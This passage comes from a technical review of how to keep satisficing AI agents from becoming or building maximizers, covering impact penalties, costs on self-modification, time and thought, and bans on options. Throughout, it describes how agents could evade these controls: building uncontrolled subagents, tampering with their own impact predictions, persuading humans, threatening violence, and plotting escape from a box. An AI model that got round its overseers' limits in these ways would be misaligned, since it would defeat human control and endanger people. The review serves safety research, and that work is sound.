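She had also suggested giving a veto to both M(εu+v) and M(εu−v), which would stop v from rising as well as falling. Armstrong thought this resembled giving the veto to an agent that gathers resources before it learns whether it wants v or −v. Taylor replied that such an agent would not care if S(u) raised v by one, but M(εu−v) would object.

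Her final objection is harder to answer. Suppose the designer can calculate the default expected value of each possible goal v. The designer can then set up a lottery over agents that maximize εu+v or εu−v, for almost every v, and let the winner take over the world. By adjusting the odds, it can keep the expected value of almost every v near its default.

Suppose there is only one goal, v, which runs from 0 to 1 and would have an expected value of 0.3 if nobody interfered. A lottery with a 30 percent chance of a maximizer that brings v to 1 and a 70 percent chance of a minimizer that brings it to 0 also has an expected value of 0.3, but an optimizer takes over either way. Taylor concluded that the scheme might work only if human values had a substantial probability within the designer's range of possible goals. Armstrong had hoped to do without that condition, and he did not reply to the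 lottery in the thread.

### Penalizing distance from a baseline

A simpler approach dispenses with the two maximizers and subtracts a penalty from the agent's score:

score(a) = task score(a) − λ × D(a).

Here D(a) is the distance between the world after option a and some baseline world, and λ sets the weight of that distance. Armstrong and Levinstein gave this general form in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), with μ in place of λ. They capped the task score but not the penalty, so that no success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact. Researchers still use the form. For example, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an action by its outcome minus a multiple of its harm rate relative to a reference action.

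Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To give this a real probability, they send the activation signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. One of their measures of the distance between the worlds with the AI on and off uses billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It compares the probability of each combination of values in the two cases and takes the largest difference.

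Because this distance compares probabilities rather than averages, it detects simple versions of Taylor's lottery. If v would certainly have been 0.3, the lottery cuts the probability of that outcome from 1 to 0. But in a realistic case, the probability is spread over a vast number of combinations, each very unlikely. A lottery among a thousand equally likely optimizers, each forcing a different combination, raises no probability by more than about 0.001, so the largest difference stays small.

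Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures what the agent is able to do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N, which need have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and pursued Rᵢ perfectly from then on. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. In the version that Overman and Bayati (2026) set out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent's reward becomes

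R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Because of the absolute value, AUP penalizes gains in ability as much as losses, which makes it promising against maximizers. In an earlier post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner argued that creating a powerful, widely applicable optimizer changes an agent's ability to achieve most goals far more than a narrow improvement to an algorithm does. The auxiliary rewards don't have to be well chosen. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated rewards led to conservative, effective behavior in gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares).

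However, AUP may not penalize a satisficer for rewriting itself as a u-maximizer. Qᵢ is already calculated as if the agent will pursue Rᵢ perfectly, so changing the agent's decision rule doesn't change Qᵢ if the agent's model assumes the agent can still take any later action. AUP penalizes the rewrite only if the model accounts for the fact that a committed u-maximizer will never choose to pursue Rᵢ, or if the rewrite brings new resources.

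### How large λ has to be

Suppose a satisficer applies a threshold of 0.9 to the score after the penalty. It can do a job itself, with a task score of 0.96, or build a maximizer that obeys its orders, with a task score of 1. Two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 30 if the agent does nothing. Doing the job itself uses up some materials and lowers these values to 9 and 27, so the distance is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1. Building the maximizer raises them to 50 and 70, so the distance is (40 + 40)/40 = 2.

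| λ | Do the job | Build the maximizer | Permitted at θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.958 | 0.960 | Both |
| 0.04 | 0.956 | 0.920 | Both |
| 0.2 | 0.940 | 0.600 | Only the job |
| 1 | 0.860 | −1.000 | Neither |

The requirement works as intended when λ is above 0.05 and at most 0.6, because it rules out building the maximizer but still allows doing the job. Above 0.6, it rules out doing the job too. At λ = 0.04, an agent that maximized the penalized score would do the job, but the satisficer may still build the maximizer because both options meet the requirement. A satisficer therefore needs a heavier penalty than a maximizer of the same score.

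A designer who doesn't know these numbers could start with a very large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million steps in which the AI does nothing, the next step might skip the safe range. There may also be no safe range. If doing the job had a distance of 1.5, it would pass only when λ was at most 0.04, and the maximizer would pass first as λ came down.

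Overman and Bayati adjust λ while the system runs, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a safe one. They also replace attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models. On a modified version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. This is some progress from 2025, when *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* described impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. But the method controls the long-run rate of harmful outcomes, and λ rises only after one has happened, which is too late if that outcome is the agent permanently becoming a maximizer.

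Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks the agent's aims, placing an AUP-style term above the task reward, with weights far enough apart that no success at the task can outweigh a significant impact. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety violation stays bounded even if the agent has learned each aim imperfectly, and extends the result to agents that create other agents. In the single-step version, though, the low-impact term compares the expected values of auxiliary utilities before and after an action, so it could fail to penalize a lottery like Taylor's until the result was known.

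### Choosing the baseline

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews three possible baselines. One is the world as the agent found it, which gives the agent a reason to reverse every change, including those made by people. Another is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, which gives the agent a reason to cancel its own effects, including the useful ones. The Arbital entry *low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been. Some canceling is welcome, such as when a robot on its way to fetch groceries closes the door it opened.

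A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, which removes the agent's reason to cancel its past effects. This baseline is unsuitable where stopping is dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car entering a curve. The agent also isn't penalized for the later effects of whatever it has already set in motion. If it has started a maximizer, doing nothing leaves the maximizer running, so the baseline already includes the damage the maximizer does from then on.

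Any baseline in which the agent does nothing depends on what others would do in its place. *Low impact* describes two AIs that share a task, each of which would take over if the other stopped. Each calculates that the result would be nearly the same without it, so each measures its own impact as almost zero, however much the two achieve together. An agent could create this situation itself by building a backup that would take over its task.

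Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar effect on purpose. In their example, two AIs help aim a laser to deflect an asteroid. One supplies the x-coordinate and the other the y-coordinate, and each calculates its impact as if the other were off. In that case the laser would miss, so each AI can give its answer without a penalty. This works only as long as neither can observe that the other is running.

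### Helpers that leave the agent unchanged

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent can avoid the AUP penalty by building a second robot. The agent is in a gridworld and earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty is determined by a single auxiliary reward, which is for a robot reaching a red button. The agent can assemble the second robot from nearby parts.

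Under the stepwise baseline, the agent programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then act without any restriction. While the agent builds and activates the helper, the agent's own route to the red button stays the same length, so it incurs no penalty. From then on the agent does nothing, which never incurs a penalty because the measure compares doing nothing with itself.

One repair compares how things would develop over several turns if the agent followed some standard policy. The helper can get around this by protecting the agent's abilities only while the agent follows that policy. This workaround fails if the standard policy is to do nothing, because the agent is already doing nothing and the helper cannot tell the hypothetical case from the real one.

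If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the helper gains less. The agent would incur a penalty for taking the short route to the blue button, which passes close to the red one, because it would become better able to reach the red button. The helper can take that route freely as long as the agent can't control the helper. If the agent could shout "go south" and the helper would obey, the helper's position would add to the agent's own power. The helper still cannot press the red button, because then the agent could have earned the red reward just by waiting. Armstrong describes this as a weaker restriction, because AUP was meant to keep the agent from gaining the power to do something, while the helper only has to refrain from doing it.

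The worked example also changes if the helper is a maximizer that doesn't obey the agent. If building it leaves the auxiliary goals at 10 and 30, the distance is zero and the score is 1 for any λ. At λ = 1, where doing the job failed, building this maximizer is the only option that passes. Raising λ can therefore push a satisficer toward building a helper that nobody controls.

Armstrong points out that the agent doesn't need a helper to exploit this weakness, because it can restrict its own future actions. If it made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without a penalty. Naiff and Goel add that the agent might persuade a human to act for it.

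In the comments, one reader asked whether a child who breaks a vase is responsible, or his parents are. The answer depends on details such as the child's age, so the reader expected a robust impact measure to need detailed knowledge of its surroundings too. Another reader disagreed, arguing that simple measures already work in complex environments and that the question of responsibility is a distraction.

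The problem arises because AUP measures the agent's own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related point that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. Measures that penalize only lost abilities do better. Armstrong found that a helper does not let the agent get around them. But a helper can still make the agent more powerful, and a sufficiently powerful agent can do drastic things without losing any of its options.

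A measure based on facts about the world, like Armstrong and Levinstein's, treats a change the same whoever caused it. The designer-and-verifier scheme has the same advantage, because a helper that seizes resources hinders the verifier as much as S(u) would by seizing them itself. But someone has to choose which facts count. Naiff and Goel relay an example in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial compared with that shift.

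### Driving impact toward zero

An agent that maximizes the penalized score always has a reason to reduce its impact further. *Mild optimization* explains that an AI painting a car this way would search strange extremes to reduce its impact slightly, and would tend to break any measure with a subtle flaw. In an example from *low impact*, an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

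The form of the penalty can make this worse. One proposed penalty had a denominator that could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes, so an agent with this penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of a vast impact.

*Mild optimization* suggests an AI for which a fairly low impact is good enough. A satisficer could have a second threshold, δ, and accept an option only if

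E[U | a] ≥ θ and D(a) ≤ δ.

Once an option's impact is below δ, the agent gains nothing by reducing it further, so the threshold removes the agent's reason to spread across galaxies. Success at the task also cannot justify exceeding δ, as it can justify more impact when the agent subtracts a penalty. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent with a fixed tolerance needs accurate impact measurements mainly in the low-impact region, and that overestimating impact is safer than underestimating it.

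It matters which quantity has the threshold. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects within an allowed loss of task performance. An agent that reduces side effects as far as that allowance permits is still minimizing impact, so the impact measure remains under optimization pressure.

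Even with a threshold on impact, the agent faces some pressure to reduce impact when the only way to reach θ has an impact just above δ. The rule also permits extreme plans whose measured impact happens to be low, though it gives the agent no reason to look for them. If D is an expected distance, a δ of 0.1 permits a 1 in 1,000 chance of an impact of 100. If δ applies to each action separately, a hundred permitted actions can add up to a large change. A limit on the total would prevent this, but an agent near the limit would have a reason to cancel its earlier effects, including good ones.

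The agent also has to keep the low-impact requirement. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an agent committed to low impact should make sure its future versions are too, but they don't find this fully reassuring. The agent calculates its own impact, so it might change the part of itself that makes the prediction. Naiff and Goel think an agent has a stronger incentive to do this than to tamper with an ordinary reward, because if it falsely believes its impact is low, it can pursue its goals in the real world. With two thresholds, the agent needs this false belief only if it has no other acceptable option, but the rule still permits it to change how it predicts impact if the predicted impact of that change is small.

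A low-impact requirement can also allow an agent to become a maximizer without any deception. If the game show were the last thing Sally ever did, becoming a maximizer would give her at most one more paperclip than remaining a satisficer, so any reasonable limit on impact would allow the change.

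## Costs on self-modification and on optimizing

A low-impact requirement would let Sally turn herself into a maximizer, because the change makes so little difference to the world. A cost on the change itself would count against it however small its effects were. One reply to Armstrong is that satisficers already face such a cost, because satisficing means optimizing with every cost included, even those of gathering information and calculating. A maximizer's utility might be p, the number of paperclips, while a satisficer's is p minus the cost of deciding how to make them. On this view, the satisficer stops deliberating when further thought would cost more than it gained, and it doesn't become a maximizer because maximizing has a high cost.

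An agent like this weighs gains against costs and takes the best balance, so it is arguably a maximizer. The satisficer in Armstrong's argument instead has a threshold, θ, and may take any option that still reaches θ after the cost is counted. A cost that doesn't lower U has no effect under the threshold rule.

### When a cost deters

The following conditions are this report's own calculation, not Armstrong's or his commenters'. As before, s is the expected utility of remaining a satisficer. Let m now be the expected utility of becoming a maximizer before subtracting any cost, and let c be the cost in the same units. Switching therefore has expected utility m − c. Suppose the agent has only these two options.

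If s is at least θ, the agent may stay as it is, but it may also switch unless c exceeds m − θ. If s is below θ, staying is not good enough, so the agent must switch unless c exceeds m − θ. Above that cost, neither option is good enough and the agent follows its fallback rule. If the rule is to stay put, the agent remains a satisficer. If the rule is to take the best available option, the agent still switches until c exceeds m − s.

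| Value of staying | Fallback rule | Cost needed to prevent switching |
|---|---|---|
| At least θ | Not used | c > m − θ |
| Below θ | Stay put | c > m − θ |
| Below θ | Take the best available | c > m − s |

For Sally, θ is 9, s is 8.5 and m is 9. Any positive cost brings the value of switching below 9 and leaves her with no satisfactory option. If her fallback is to stay put, any such cost keeps her a satisficer. If her fallback is to take the best available option, she still switches until the cost exceeds 0.5.

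If the top prize rises from 10 paperclips to 12, remaining a satisficer is still worth 8.5, because she would still accept the 9, but becoming a maximizer is worth (8 + 12)/2 = 10 before the cost. Switching is then good enough up to a cost of 1. If she takes the best available option when nothing is good enough, she also switches at costs up to 1.5.

Lowering her threshold to 8 would make remaining a satisficer acceptable, but the cost would then have to exceed 2 to rule out the change. An agent with a lower threshold can lose more in becoming a maximizer and still meet it. At a threshold of 8, a status-quo default would keep her a satisficer without any cost, so costs matter most when remaining a satisficer falls short of the threshold.

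### Costs that exist anyway

Even if a designer adds no penalties, rewriting a program takes computation and time, and so does maximizing afterward. But limited computation can also favor the change. Armstrong added a note to *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that even an agent that chooses whole strategies in advance may become a maximizer as a precaution if it isn't sure it can work out all the right strategies beforehand.

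The rewrite might also go wrong. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself will usually have good reason not to, because a more capable successor would threaten it much as advanced AI threatens people. In one example, a paperclip-making AI gives a more capable successor an exact copy of its objective. If that objective counts only the paperclips that the agent itself makes, the successor has a reason to eliminate its maker as a rival for resources.

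Salib thinks whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor with its own goals. An AI that can recognize the danger but can't yet remove it should hold off on improving itself. Once it can align its successor, it no longer has that reason to hold off.

This deterrent is weaker for a satisficer. Suppose a failed rewrite would leave the agent with nothing. A risk r of failure then lowers expected utility by r × m. Take m = 10, s = 9.9 and θ = 9. An agent that chose the option with higher expected utility would reject any rewrite with a risk above 1 percent, while the satisficer may accept a risk of up to 10 percent. Salib is also concerned with successors more capable than the original. A rewrite that changes only how the agent chooses, and not U or the agent's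 abilities, may carry less risk.

An agent may also give too little weight to errors that appear late. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, reexamined the finding by Everitt and colleagues that self-modification is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its current goals. They compared four imperfections and found that self-modification can make an agent steadily worse if its choices fall slightly short of the best, but not if its utility function, model of the world or discount rate is slightly wrong.

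In their model, the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If its choices may fall short by up to ε, the most it can lose in future value after t steps is

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss can grow because the agent discounts distant harms. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the future is worth at most 10, and the agent could have lost all of that by step 67 through changes that looked nearly harmless at the start. A satisficer deliberately accepts shortfalls, so it could approve similar changes.

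The formula describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent's utility function neither rewards nor penalizes self-modification, so the formula doesn't show how much a penalty would help. They suspect many realistic models would deteriorate in the same way over long periods, but say this needs checking.

### One payment for a lasting gain

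Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems will be highly motivated to find beneficial changes to themselves because the changes last forever. To deter an agent from modifying itself, a one-time penalty therefore has to outweigh the gains from all later decisions.

Suppose Sally expects to play the game show n times with a top prize of 12, and her threshold is 9n for the whole series. Remaining a satisficer is worth 8.5n, and rewriting herself before the first show is worth 10n − c. A cost of 20 would easily deter her from switching for a single show. With 14 shows, switching is worth 120 and staying is worth 119. Neither meets her threshold of 126, so she switches if her fallback is to take the best available option. With 20 shows, only switching meets her threshold of 180, so she must switch whatever her fallback is.

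Discounting limits this effect. If Sally values each show at 90 percent of the one before, an endless series of gains of 1.5 is worth only 15, less than a cost of 20. *On Regularised Utility Functions* (2019), a blog post about adding penalties to an AI's goals, recommends heavy discounting for a similar reason, along with giving the AI small goals. An AI that wants only a million paperclips has little reason to accept an enormous upfront cost. But Tětek and colleagues found that heavier discounting speeds up the worst-case deterioration. It makes an agent less willing to accept the cost of a rewrite, but also less concerned about the rewrite's later effects.

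Natural costs also tend to fall as an agent becomes more capable, because it may find ways to compute with fewer resources and learn to make successors safely. With a top prize of 12 and a single show, a cost of 2 keeps Sally a satisficer under either fallback rule. If getting better at rewriting herself lowers the cost to 1, she must switch. The deterrent is therefore likely to be weakest in the most capable agents, where drift would matter most.

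### Charges that a designer adds

A designer can add a penalty for using computation or energy to the agent's utility function, and can keep the penalty high as the agent improves. *On Regularised Utility Functions* compares this to regularization in machine learning, where developers penalize, for example, large weights in a neural network to stop it from fitting its training data too closely. The post argues that an AI will respect a penalty in its utility function more than an outside limit, which it would have a reason to evade.

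The agent could still reduce the penalty in ways the designer didn't intend. If the penalty were based on the number of arithmetic operations of a particular kind, the agent might move to hardware that worked differently. If it were based on energy use, the agent might invent a reversible computer that used almost none. According to the post, developing these inventions would take a great deal of computation and energy, so the penalty itself discourages them. But if the expected reward were large enough, the agent might accept the penalty and develop them anyway.

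An agent can usually get around a limit on computation more easily by delegating than by inventing a new kind of computer. *The subagent problem is really hard* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an AI that must achieve a goal using a limited number of computer cycles. The AI can use those cycles to create another agent with the same goal and no limit. A penalty for rewriting its own code would be even easier to avoid, because building another agent leaves that code unchanged.

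The relevant cost is therefore that of the least costly way to create a maximizer. Suppose rewriting herself costs Sally 2, but sending a maximizing helper to play in her place costs 0.3. With a top prize of 12, the helper is worth 9.7, which is good enough, so the cost of rewriting has only changed which maximizer she creates.

### Charging for time

*Mild optimization* links to a proposal by Linda Linsefors, from 2019, that would charge an agent for time. The agent maximizes

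U(T) − λT,

where T is the time at which it finishes, counted from when it starts optimizing, and λ is the charge per unit of time. U has a ceiling and depends only on the state of the world at T. The agent chooses T itself, so the designer doesn't have to guess how long the task should take. Because U can rise only so far, more work eventually gains less than it costs, and the agent stops. If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01 per day, it never continues beyond 100 days.

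Linsefors chose time because it is a single quantity that a designer can measure without judging what is valuable, whereas an impact measure has to account for countless features of the world. The penalty applies to physical time, not to the agent's computing operations, so it is harder to avoid by delegating, since time still passes while a helper works.

But charging for a helper's time does not discourage the agent from creating a fast one. Suppose a satisficer applies a threshold of 0.9 to the score after the charge, with the same λ. It could finish a task perfectly by itself in 30 days, for a score of 0.7, or spend one day building a maximizer that finishes the task in four more, for a score of 0.95. Only the option of building the maximizer meets the threshold.

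The same pressure can produce drastic plans without a helper. A reader of the proposal imagined an AI that wants a widget whose parts would take weeks to arrive. To get it sooner, the AI threatens the world with nuclear weapons to make everyone at the widget factory work without rest. *On Regularised Utility Functions* suggests the opposite penalty, on finishing faster than an expected timeline, so that people have time to check what the AI is doing. This would remove the advantage of the fast helper but would not give the agent a reason to shut the helper down.

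The time penalty also ends at T, when a successor may still be running. Linsefors therefore suggested adding a term for the probability that the AI is off at T. The AI would count as off if a person from the start, shown the world at T, would agree that it and all its subagents and successors were off. This term penalizes a successor if the person can recognize it. The reader who imagined the widget factory objected that something bad could still arise later from innocuous-looking parts in place at T. Those parts could include components of a maximizer.

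### Charging for thought

Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, asks whether penalizing a maximizer for thinking could make it behave mildly. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so its thinking is a physical process that its utility function can depend on. If thinking lowers its utility, the agent has to weigh the benefit of looking for a better plan against the utility it loses by looking.

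The main example is a slot machine that prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1, each equally likely. The player pays k for each ticket and can cash in only the best one. If the best so far is u, another ticket is expected to improve it by (1 − u)²/2. The player should therefore stop once

u > 1 − √(2k).

At a price of 0.02 per ticket, the player should stop at the first number above 0.8. At any price above 0.5, the player should not buy even one ticket. If the tickets stand for plans and the price for the effort of evaluating a plan, an agent maximizes its total score by satisficing over plans, that is, by stopping at the first one above a certain value.

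Kinniment suggests that this mildness might be reflectively stable by default, since the agent is already a maximizer and has no special choice rule to lose. But the agent in the model can only buy another ticket or stop. It can't remove the charge or build a successor, so the model doesn't show whether it would if it could.

Outside the model, delegation is again the main difficulty. Kinniment observes that the charge would have to cover thinking done by the agent's helpers and successors, but not all the thinking people do in the future. One reader asked why the agent wouldn't build a copy of itself without the charge, since wanting to think efficiently is different from wanting its copy to do so.

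Kinniment accepts that a penalty on thinking may be impossible to specify well, but hopes that even a crude one would partly deter the agent from evading it. At first, thinking is still penalized, so the agent tends to take the first plan that is good enough. If many plans are acceptable and few of them evade the penalty, the agent will probably choose one that doesn't evade it.

The slot machine gives a rough estimate of this protection. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is an escape from the charge and always scores well enough to be accepted. If the agent accepts any plan above 0.8, about one ordinary plan in five passes, and the first acceptable plan is an escape about 0.5 percent of the time. If the charge on thinking is so low that the agent holds out for a plan above 0.99, the figure rises to about 9 percent. A higher charge therefore helps, because it leads the agent to accept a lower score.

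But these figures apply to an agent that doesn't expect to find an escape. If it knows that one plan in 1,000 is an escape worth V, and considering each plan carries a penalty of 0.02, it should keep looking whenever V is above 21, even if it already has a perfect ordinary plan. Kinniment expects escapes to score extremely well, so an agent that knew about them might search until it found one.

Kinniment warns that the agent could also change suddenly from satisficing to maximizing. Once it avoids part of the penalty, it can search harder, which makes it more likely to find a way around the rest. Kinniment doesn't expect a straightforward version of this approach to make real agents reliably mild, but considers the general direction promising.

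### Charging for a successor

A reader of Kinniment's post proposed penalizing the agent for consuming negentropy, roughly the usable order that any physical process consumes, and thought this would limit the system. But *Tackling the subagent problem* (Armstrong, 2016) lists a limit on negentropy among the restrictions that an AI can evade by creating a subagent. To prevent this, the penalty would have to cover everything the subagent consumes, and the designer would have to define what counts as a subagent.

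Armstrong's post explores a measure that could be used to set such a penalty. An AI called Clippy wants a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the others. Clippy is about to be put to sleep but can program a robot to act for it. Shortly after Clippy falls asleep, a voice will announce where the paperclip is. A robot that picks a door at random has a 1 percent chance of success, while one that understands the announcement is certain to succeed. The difference gives some indication of how much information the robot processes, and therefore of how much of an agent it is.

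Armstrong then adds a human guard who tries to keep the robot away from the doors. A robot that negotiates with the guard or tricks him has to process a lot of information. One with a cannon only has to aim at him, and one with a neutron bomb can kill him without looking. If Clippy were penalized for the information its successor processed, getting past the guard with the bomb would incur the smallest penalty.

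## Restrictions on the options

A large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty, so a designer may prefer to remove the unwanted acts from the agent's options. If the agent has no option to become or build a maximizer, it no longer matters whether doing so would be good enough. This defense is logically sound, but it is hard to specify which acts to remove and to make sure the agent keeps leaving them out.

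### Satisficing over a smaller set

Let A be the set of everything the agent could do, and let B contain the acts that a designer wants to exclude. The agent may take an option a only if

a ∈ A, a ∉ B and E[U | a] ≥ θ.

An act in B fails the middle condition, so the agent cannot select it, no matter how high its expected utility or how low the threshold. Tie-breaking doesn't change this, because a tie-breaking rule chooses only among options that meet the conditions.

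The fallback rule needs the same restriction. If nothing outside B reaches θ, the agent should fall back on the best option outside B, because the best option in A may be in B.

The restriction can keep Sally a satisficer at her original threshold of 9, where a status-quo default did not. If becoming a maximizer is in B, she has no other way to change, and her fallback rule also excludes the acts in B, she remains a satisficer even though this is worth only 8.5. But suppose she can also delete the restriction and then become a maximizer, a plan worth 9. Unless that plan is also in B, it is her only good-enough option and she must take it. B must therefore include every way of removing acts from B.

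The definition of B also has to account for risk. If B contains only acts certain to produce a maximizer, the agent can still choose a plan with a 99 percent chance of producing one. But if B contains every act with any chance of producing one, the agent has almost no options left, since even selling someone a computer might contribute. Long plans raise a similar problem, because each step in assembling a maximizer may be harmless by itself.

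### Four restrictions compared

A ban on self-rewriting leaves the agent free to build a maximizer, or to choose the best option every time. The ban may also be hard to enforce. In the comments on *The subagent problem is really hard*, one reader suggested denying AIs access to their own source code, perhaps by running them on specialized hardware. Someone replied that this is possible but adds another point of failure. An AI might work out how it is built by watching how it runs, and once one AI exists, there are plenty of tools for building others.

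A ban on creating new agents forbids a satisficer from building a maximizing helper, but it forbids the satisficer from rewriting itself only if the modified version counts as a new agent. Another reader pointed out that humans, though powerful minds, find it very hard to create agents. Someone replied that people would be considerably better at it if they could copy their brains and modify the copies at will, which is much closer to an AI's situation.

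A designer could instead allow successors, but only those that the agent can prove will satisfice. The agent could then upgrade itself and delegate work, but it could not rewrite itself into a maximizer or build one, as long as the rule counts the result as a successor. However, the agent may be unable to find the proofs it needs.

Under the last restriction, the agent proposes plans, and a separate mechanism that it cannot alter compares them with θ and picks one. A mechanism that picks at random will sometimes pick the best plan, while one that takes the first acceptable plan in a fixed order at least never searches for the best. Either mechanism might pick a plan to build a maximizer. To rule this out, *Mild optimization* adds that the agent must not create any computation in its environment, or any conditional step in its plans, more complicated than a pocket calculator. Such an agent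 could do little of the work that people want from advanced AI.

| Restriction | Rewriting itself | Building a maximizer | Choosing like a maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-rewriting | Closed | Open | Open |
| No new agents | Closed only if a new version counts as a new agent | Closed, if the definition of "agent" is adequate | Open |
| Only successors proved to satisfice | Closed | Closed for anything that counts as a successor | Open |
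| Fixed procedure out of reach | Closed | Open, unless the procedure also limits what the agent builds | Depends on the procedure |

Choosing like a maximizer is hard to exclude because it consists of ordinary acts. Excluding only the best option, by adding it to B, achieves little because the second-best option then becomes the best available. Excluding every option above a certain level of the goal would work better, but this gives the agent a target range, so the goal itself rules out maximizing, rather than a restriction on the options.

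### Defining agents and maximizers

A ban on building agents has to define "agent", which Armstrong thinks is almost impossible. He asks whether a corporation counts, or an employee, or a person whom the AI has seduced. A thousand pieces of code on different computers might count if they occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads through the population might turn everyone into the AI's agents. A ban broad enough to cover all of these would stop the AI from hiring anyone or publishing an argument, but if only recognizable robots and programs were banned, the AI could still get help in many other ways.

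The best definition of an agent that Armstrong had found is something that reacts to events and makes plans. Capable agents would divert a meteor heading toward Earth, for instance, so an event that should have had a large influence on the future would have little. But an AI could program its helpers not to react in whatever way the definition specified. Armstrong also imagines an alien agent on an asteroid that will optimize the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. By obeying the ban on subagents, the AI would bring about the kind of outcome the ban was meant to prevent.

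Agency also comes in degrees. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong suggests calibrating a scale of information processing for Clippy's robot. Opening a random door is near the bottom of the scale, and Clippy moving into the robot and controlling it fully is at the top. A ban would need a cutoff on this scale, and the robot with the neutron bomb could well fall below it.

"Maximizer" is no easier to define. If it means something that always takes the best option, a ban on maximizers would prohibit a navigation app that always finds the shortest route, even though the app chooses only among routes. It would also permit a powerful agent that takes the best option in 99 decisions out of 100.

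Restricting what helpers can do, rather than whether they exist, leads to similar trouble. Suppose a designer requires that the AI's influence end if the AI stops. According to Armstrong, this gives the AI a reason to create powerful helpers that would carefully reverse their previous influence if anyone destroyed the AI. Impact measures also restrict options indirectly, but Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* describes how helpers can get around those too.

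One reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suspected that encoding "safe" for a satisficer is as hard as constructing a safe utility function, in which case satisficing saves the designer little work. That may be too pessimistic, because excluding maximizers does not require a full account of what people value. But the restriction must cover every harmful kind of helper, not only maximizers.

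### Nearest unblocked strategies

Even a long list of banned acts may leave out an act very similar to a banned one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. When the AI starts planning to give people heroin, its programmers add a penalty of 100 units of utility for that. The AI then plans to give them cocaine, and next to invent a drug that isn't on the list. After further penalties, it considers building a separate system to administer the heroin, paying humans to do it, and running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Each time, the new plan is the smallest change that avoids the latest penalty.

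Arbital gives three preconditions for this pattern. The AI's search must allow a similar option to satisfy the same criterion when one option is blocked. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the similar options. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value in that domain. Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second precondition. If a program avoids the center square, its programmer can check every other square and confirm that none is strategically almost the same.

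A satisficer that can build things in the real world meets all three, but the problem affects it differently from a maximizer. When a designer blocks a maximizer's best option, it moves to the next best, which is often a close variant. A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options doesn't favor such variants. Suppose it has 1,000 acceptable options, 50 of which create a maximizer, and the designer bans 45 of those 50. The chance of creating a maximizer falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. But over a hundred independent choices, the chance is still about 41 percent.

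Some satisficers are more likely to choose a variant of conversion that the designer missed. If the agent considers the easiest plans first and conversion was at the top of its list, it will probably soon reach a variant that is nearly as easy. If only a maximizer can reach the threshold, as in Sally's case, the agent must take any such variant.

Arbital recommends that AIs choose from a list of approved strategies, rather than use any strategy that isn't forbidden. Armstrong likewise suggests limiting an AI's outputs to a specific set, so that it cannot create subagents. Leaving a harmless act off the approved list only makes the AI less useful, which is safer than failing to ban a harmful one. But the approved acts have to be narrow, because an act as broad as "answer a question" includes giving an answer that persuades someone to run a program. Armstrong notes that an AI confined to a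 box and allowed only to answer questions could still plot to create an unconfined copy of itself. One of his readers suggested that the AI should ask permission before doing anything new, which would let people extend the list gradually, provided they could understand what they were approving.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in the comments on the Arbital entry that penalizing bad solutions one at a time looks hopeless. But he took this as an argument against building AIs that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal, because he expected most reasonable people to explore other designs instead of repairing this one. The reply was that the alternative he favored would probably also involve maximizing over a rich set of options at some point. For satisficers, his view suggests that restricting the options is a poor substitute for an agent that has no tendency to drift.

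### Proved successors and self-trust

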